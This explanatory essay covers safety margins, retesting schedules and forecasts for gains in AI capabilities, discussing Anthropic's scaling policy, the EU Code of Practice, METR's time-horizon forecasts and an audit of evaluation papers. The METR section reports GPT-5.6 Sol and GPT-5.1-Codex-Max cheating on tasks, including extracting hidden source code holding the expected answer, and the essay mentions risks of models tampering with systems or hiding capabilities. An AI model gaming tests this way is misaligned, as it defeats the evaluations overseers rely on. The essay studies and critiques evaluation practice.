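Companies and regulators try to allow for gains in a model's abilities before they happen. They can restrict a model before it reaches a dangerous level, retest it on a schedule, or give a verdict that holds only until a stated date. All three work better with a good estimate of how fast people will find new ways to use the same weights.

### How large a margin has to be

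Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of tasks. The model scores 30% in January, which leaves a margin of 20 points. If new scaffolds and cheaper tokens add 4 points a month, the model will reach the threshold in June. If the company waits until July to retest, the model will score 54% and will already have been over the threshold for a month.

The company also needs time to run the retest and add safeguards, and its first test may have missed some of what the model could do. A sufficient margin is therefore

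margin = g × (T + L) + e,

where g is the gain per month, T is the number of months between tests, L is the number of months the company needs to test and respond, and e is the elicitation gap on the day of the test. With a gain of 4 points a month, six months between tests, one month to respond and a gap of 5 points, the margin is 4 × 7 + 5 = 33 points. The company would have to act once the model scored 17%. If the gain were only 1 point a month, it could wait until 38%.

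A company that overestimates how much a model will improve after a test will restrict harmless models, and one that underestimates it will act too late. Gains also come in jumps, and a jump as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3 would take a model from zero to well past a danger level of 50%.

Anthropic tried to set a margin in terms of training compute. The original 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, called for a 6× buffer, according to the changelog in the 2026 version. Roughly, a model that passed its tests should still fall short of the danger threshold if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold. AISI estimates that elicitation techniques produce 5-fold to 20-fold gains, so a single technique would use up nearly the whole buffer at the low end and more than three times the buffer at the high end.

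Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly.

### An attempt to forecast the gains

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the missing rate by extending Davidson and colleagues' analysis of individual enhancements. They asked how the compute-equivalent gain grows over time as people add more enhancements to the same base model, so that they could assess the risk from publishing a model's weights or having them stolen.

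They produced only "very rough estimates" and warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified. They mainly concluded that existing data are not enough for a good forecast. They called for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for direct tests on tasks related to dangerous abilities, which would avoid converting everything into compute and an average task.

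The safety margin a model needs could depend heavily on how enhancements combine. Three enhancements that each match a 5-fold increase in training compute would together match a 125-fold increase if their gains multiply, but little more than a 5-fold increase if they all fix the same weakness. A 6× buffer would be about right if they fix the same weakness, but roughly 20 times too small if their gains multiply. Until someone measures how enhancements combine, companies will set margins mostly by how cautious they want to be.

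### Anthropic's retesting rules

A company that can't predict the gains can still measure them by retesting. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its policy, it planned to retest every three months to catch improvements from tools and fine-tuning. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. A fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would also require a new assessment.

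Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its latest tests finished three days late because staff were still improving how they elicited the model's abilities. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much.

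The longer interval was a reasonable trade if it led to better tests. At 4 points a month, a model gains 12 points in three months and 24 in six. A hurried test every three months is therefore safer than a careful one every six only if hurrying makes the test underestimate the model's ability by less than 12 points. A poor scaffold can cause a much larger underestimate, as it did in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on memory flaws.

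The October 2024 version also replaced a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic would instead match the effort it expected from attackers and informally estimate how further research might improve a model's results. The 2025 updates kept these rules.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, announcing version 3.0 two weeks after it acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Each report has to present evidence about what the models can do and discuss whether they have crossed a danger threshold.

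Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, mentions elicitation and post-training enhancements only in its changelog. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold that makes an old model much more capable does not trigger either rule.

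Such a scaffold could go unreported for about seven months. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. At 4 points a month, the model would gain 28 points in that time. Even then, the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to repeat its old tests with the new methods, although Anthropic could choose to.

Regular reports can still correct earlier ones. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). It also downgraded one of its February verdicts because filters against bioweapon requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk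 Report*, 2026). These revisions followed incidents and a lapse in safeguards, so they don't show that the reports would catch gains from better elicitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

The rewrite drew criticism mainly for a larger change, the removal of an earlier commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises others had relied on and so made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments"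 that outsiders mostly have to take on trust.

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

This defence explains why Anthropic won't promise to pause alone, but retesting its own models would burden it far less than pausing. A better reason for dropping detailed testing rules is that, in Anthropic's experience, they go out of date. That is a good argument against fixing the amount of compute for elicitation, but a weak one against a general rule to retest old models with the best current methods, because such a rule doesn't depend on any particular method.

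### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", inadequate elicitation and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not say how large the margin should be, but suggests looking at the accuracy of similar past assessments, which would help if developers recorded their predictions and the later results.

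The elicitation requirements are more specific. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and varying the inference compute, scaffold and tools. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. It must also match the model's expected use, including any scaffolds and tools. Developers should consider how much inference compute users will have, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

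Testers need enough time and computing power for long runs and reruns. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but SecureBio had only about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers have reported about their tests, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These disclosures show which techniques a company used, but readers also need the results to judge whether more tokens or a better scaffold would have raised the score.

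Before release, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In the earlier example, the company could write in January that its explanation fails if any scaffold brings the model above 40%. If someone publishes a scaffold in March that reaches 45%, the company has to reassess the model then instead of waiting until July.

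Other grounds for an update include further post-training, access to new tools, more inference compute, and big improvements in evaluation methods. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and the ways people can use it have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed. A model with fixed weights may still need an update, because the Code counts new tools and extra inference compute as possible causes of change.

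A developer can stop updating its report on an older model every six months once the model is no longer among its most capable, even though people may still be building better scaffolds for it. The developer must still update the report if it learns of a serious change, but that depends on someone noticing the change. The Code requires developers to monitor models after release, for example through public leaderboards and outside research, and to give independent evaluators free access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. But when the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

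### A forecast with an end date

In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers and gave a verdict that covered the following six months. The dangers were AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can acquire and defend the resources it needs to run without human help.

METR estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the horizons of later OpenAI models:

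1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models together.
2. It started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally.
3. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. It concluded that further development over the six months posed little risk, unless a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute broke the trend.

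METR also checked whether it had badly underestimated the current model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model did worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's, with an estimated horizon of under an hour. Counting the model's cheating as success raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged that neither figure would change its conclusion.

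OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR accepted this without verifying it. The assurance could not cover techniques not yet invented. METR's projection accounted for future progress only by assuming that the trend of recent years would continue.

Models improved faster than a simple projection would have suggested. Under the faster of the two trends METR considered, a doubling every four months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 6.4 hours in five months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached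 roughly 16 hours.

Sixteen hours is above METR's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, but the two figures are not quite comparable. METR's forecast concerned OpenAI's models, and Anthropic built both of these. METR (2026) also changed its task set in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would raise the bound to about 21 hours, though a correction in March could lower that to about 17. On this rough conversion, Mythos Preview came close to the bound without passing it. METR's deliberately pessimistic forecast was therefore fairly accurate, while a forecast based on the average trend would have been much too low.

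METR would have struggled to measure a model with a true horizon of 13 hours, its own upper bound, because such a model would have solved nearly every task in the set. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered even this too generous to any real agent.

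Measurement became harder still in June 2026, when METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The same choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about an hour.

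In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Anyone still relying on the 20-hour limit would have been wrong by a factor of about two, but METR had said that its forecast covered only six months.

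All these comparisons involve new models. They do not show how much more GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself could do by April with better scaffolds.

### Papers without dates

Researchers rarely state in academic papers how long their results should hold, and most don't give the test date. *Frontier Lag*, an audit from September 2026, searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts included the test date.

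The audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested models and the best available grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the auditors had to estimate the test date for most papers. If they put it too late, they compared the tested model with one that did not exist yet. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, a third of the figure for all papers. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing current models, so the true gap across the whole literature could be larger than 3.52 points. Papers trailed the best models by either figure.

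A paper can fall behind because it tests an old model, or a cheaper member of a family when a stronger one is available. Neither choice affects what the tested weights can do, but the configuration does, and papers often leave it out. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. That setting can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

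The audit illustrates how several modest limitations could compound. If each of nine settings let a model keep 95% of its performance, all nine together would leave 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, they would leave 39%. This assumes the settings act independently. The audit calls that a simplification, since a good choice of one setting can make up for a poor choice of another.

About half of the abstracts also include conclusions about "AI" in general. In the audit's invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell how narrow the test was.

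The audit proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting the model and configuration behind a result. Researchers could use it alone or add it to existing standards for medical AI studies. Under the proposal, journals would enforce the checklist, and funders would require it for grants and provide access to models. A companion website lets readers enter a paper's identifier and see how the paper does.

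The auditors did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the papers' conclusions are wrong. A newer model with better tools might still fail at the same tasks. The checklist also depends on what researchers disclose, and even a fully documented result can go out of date.
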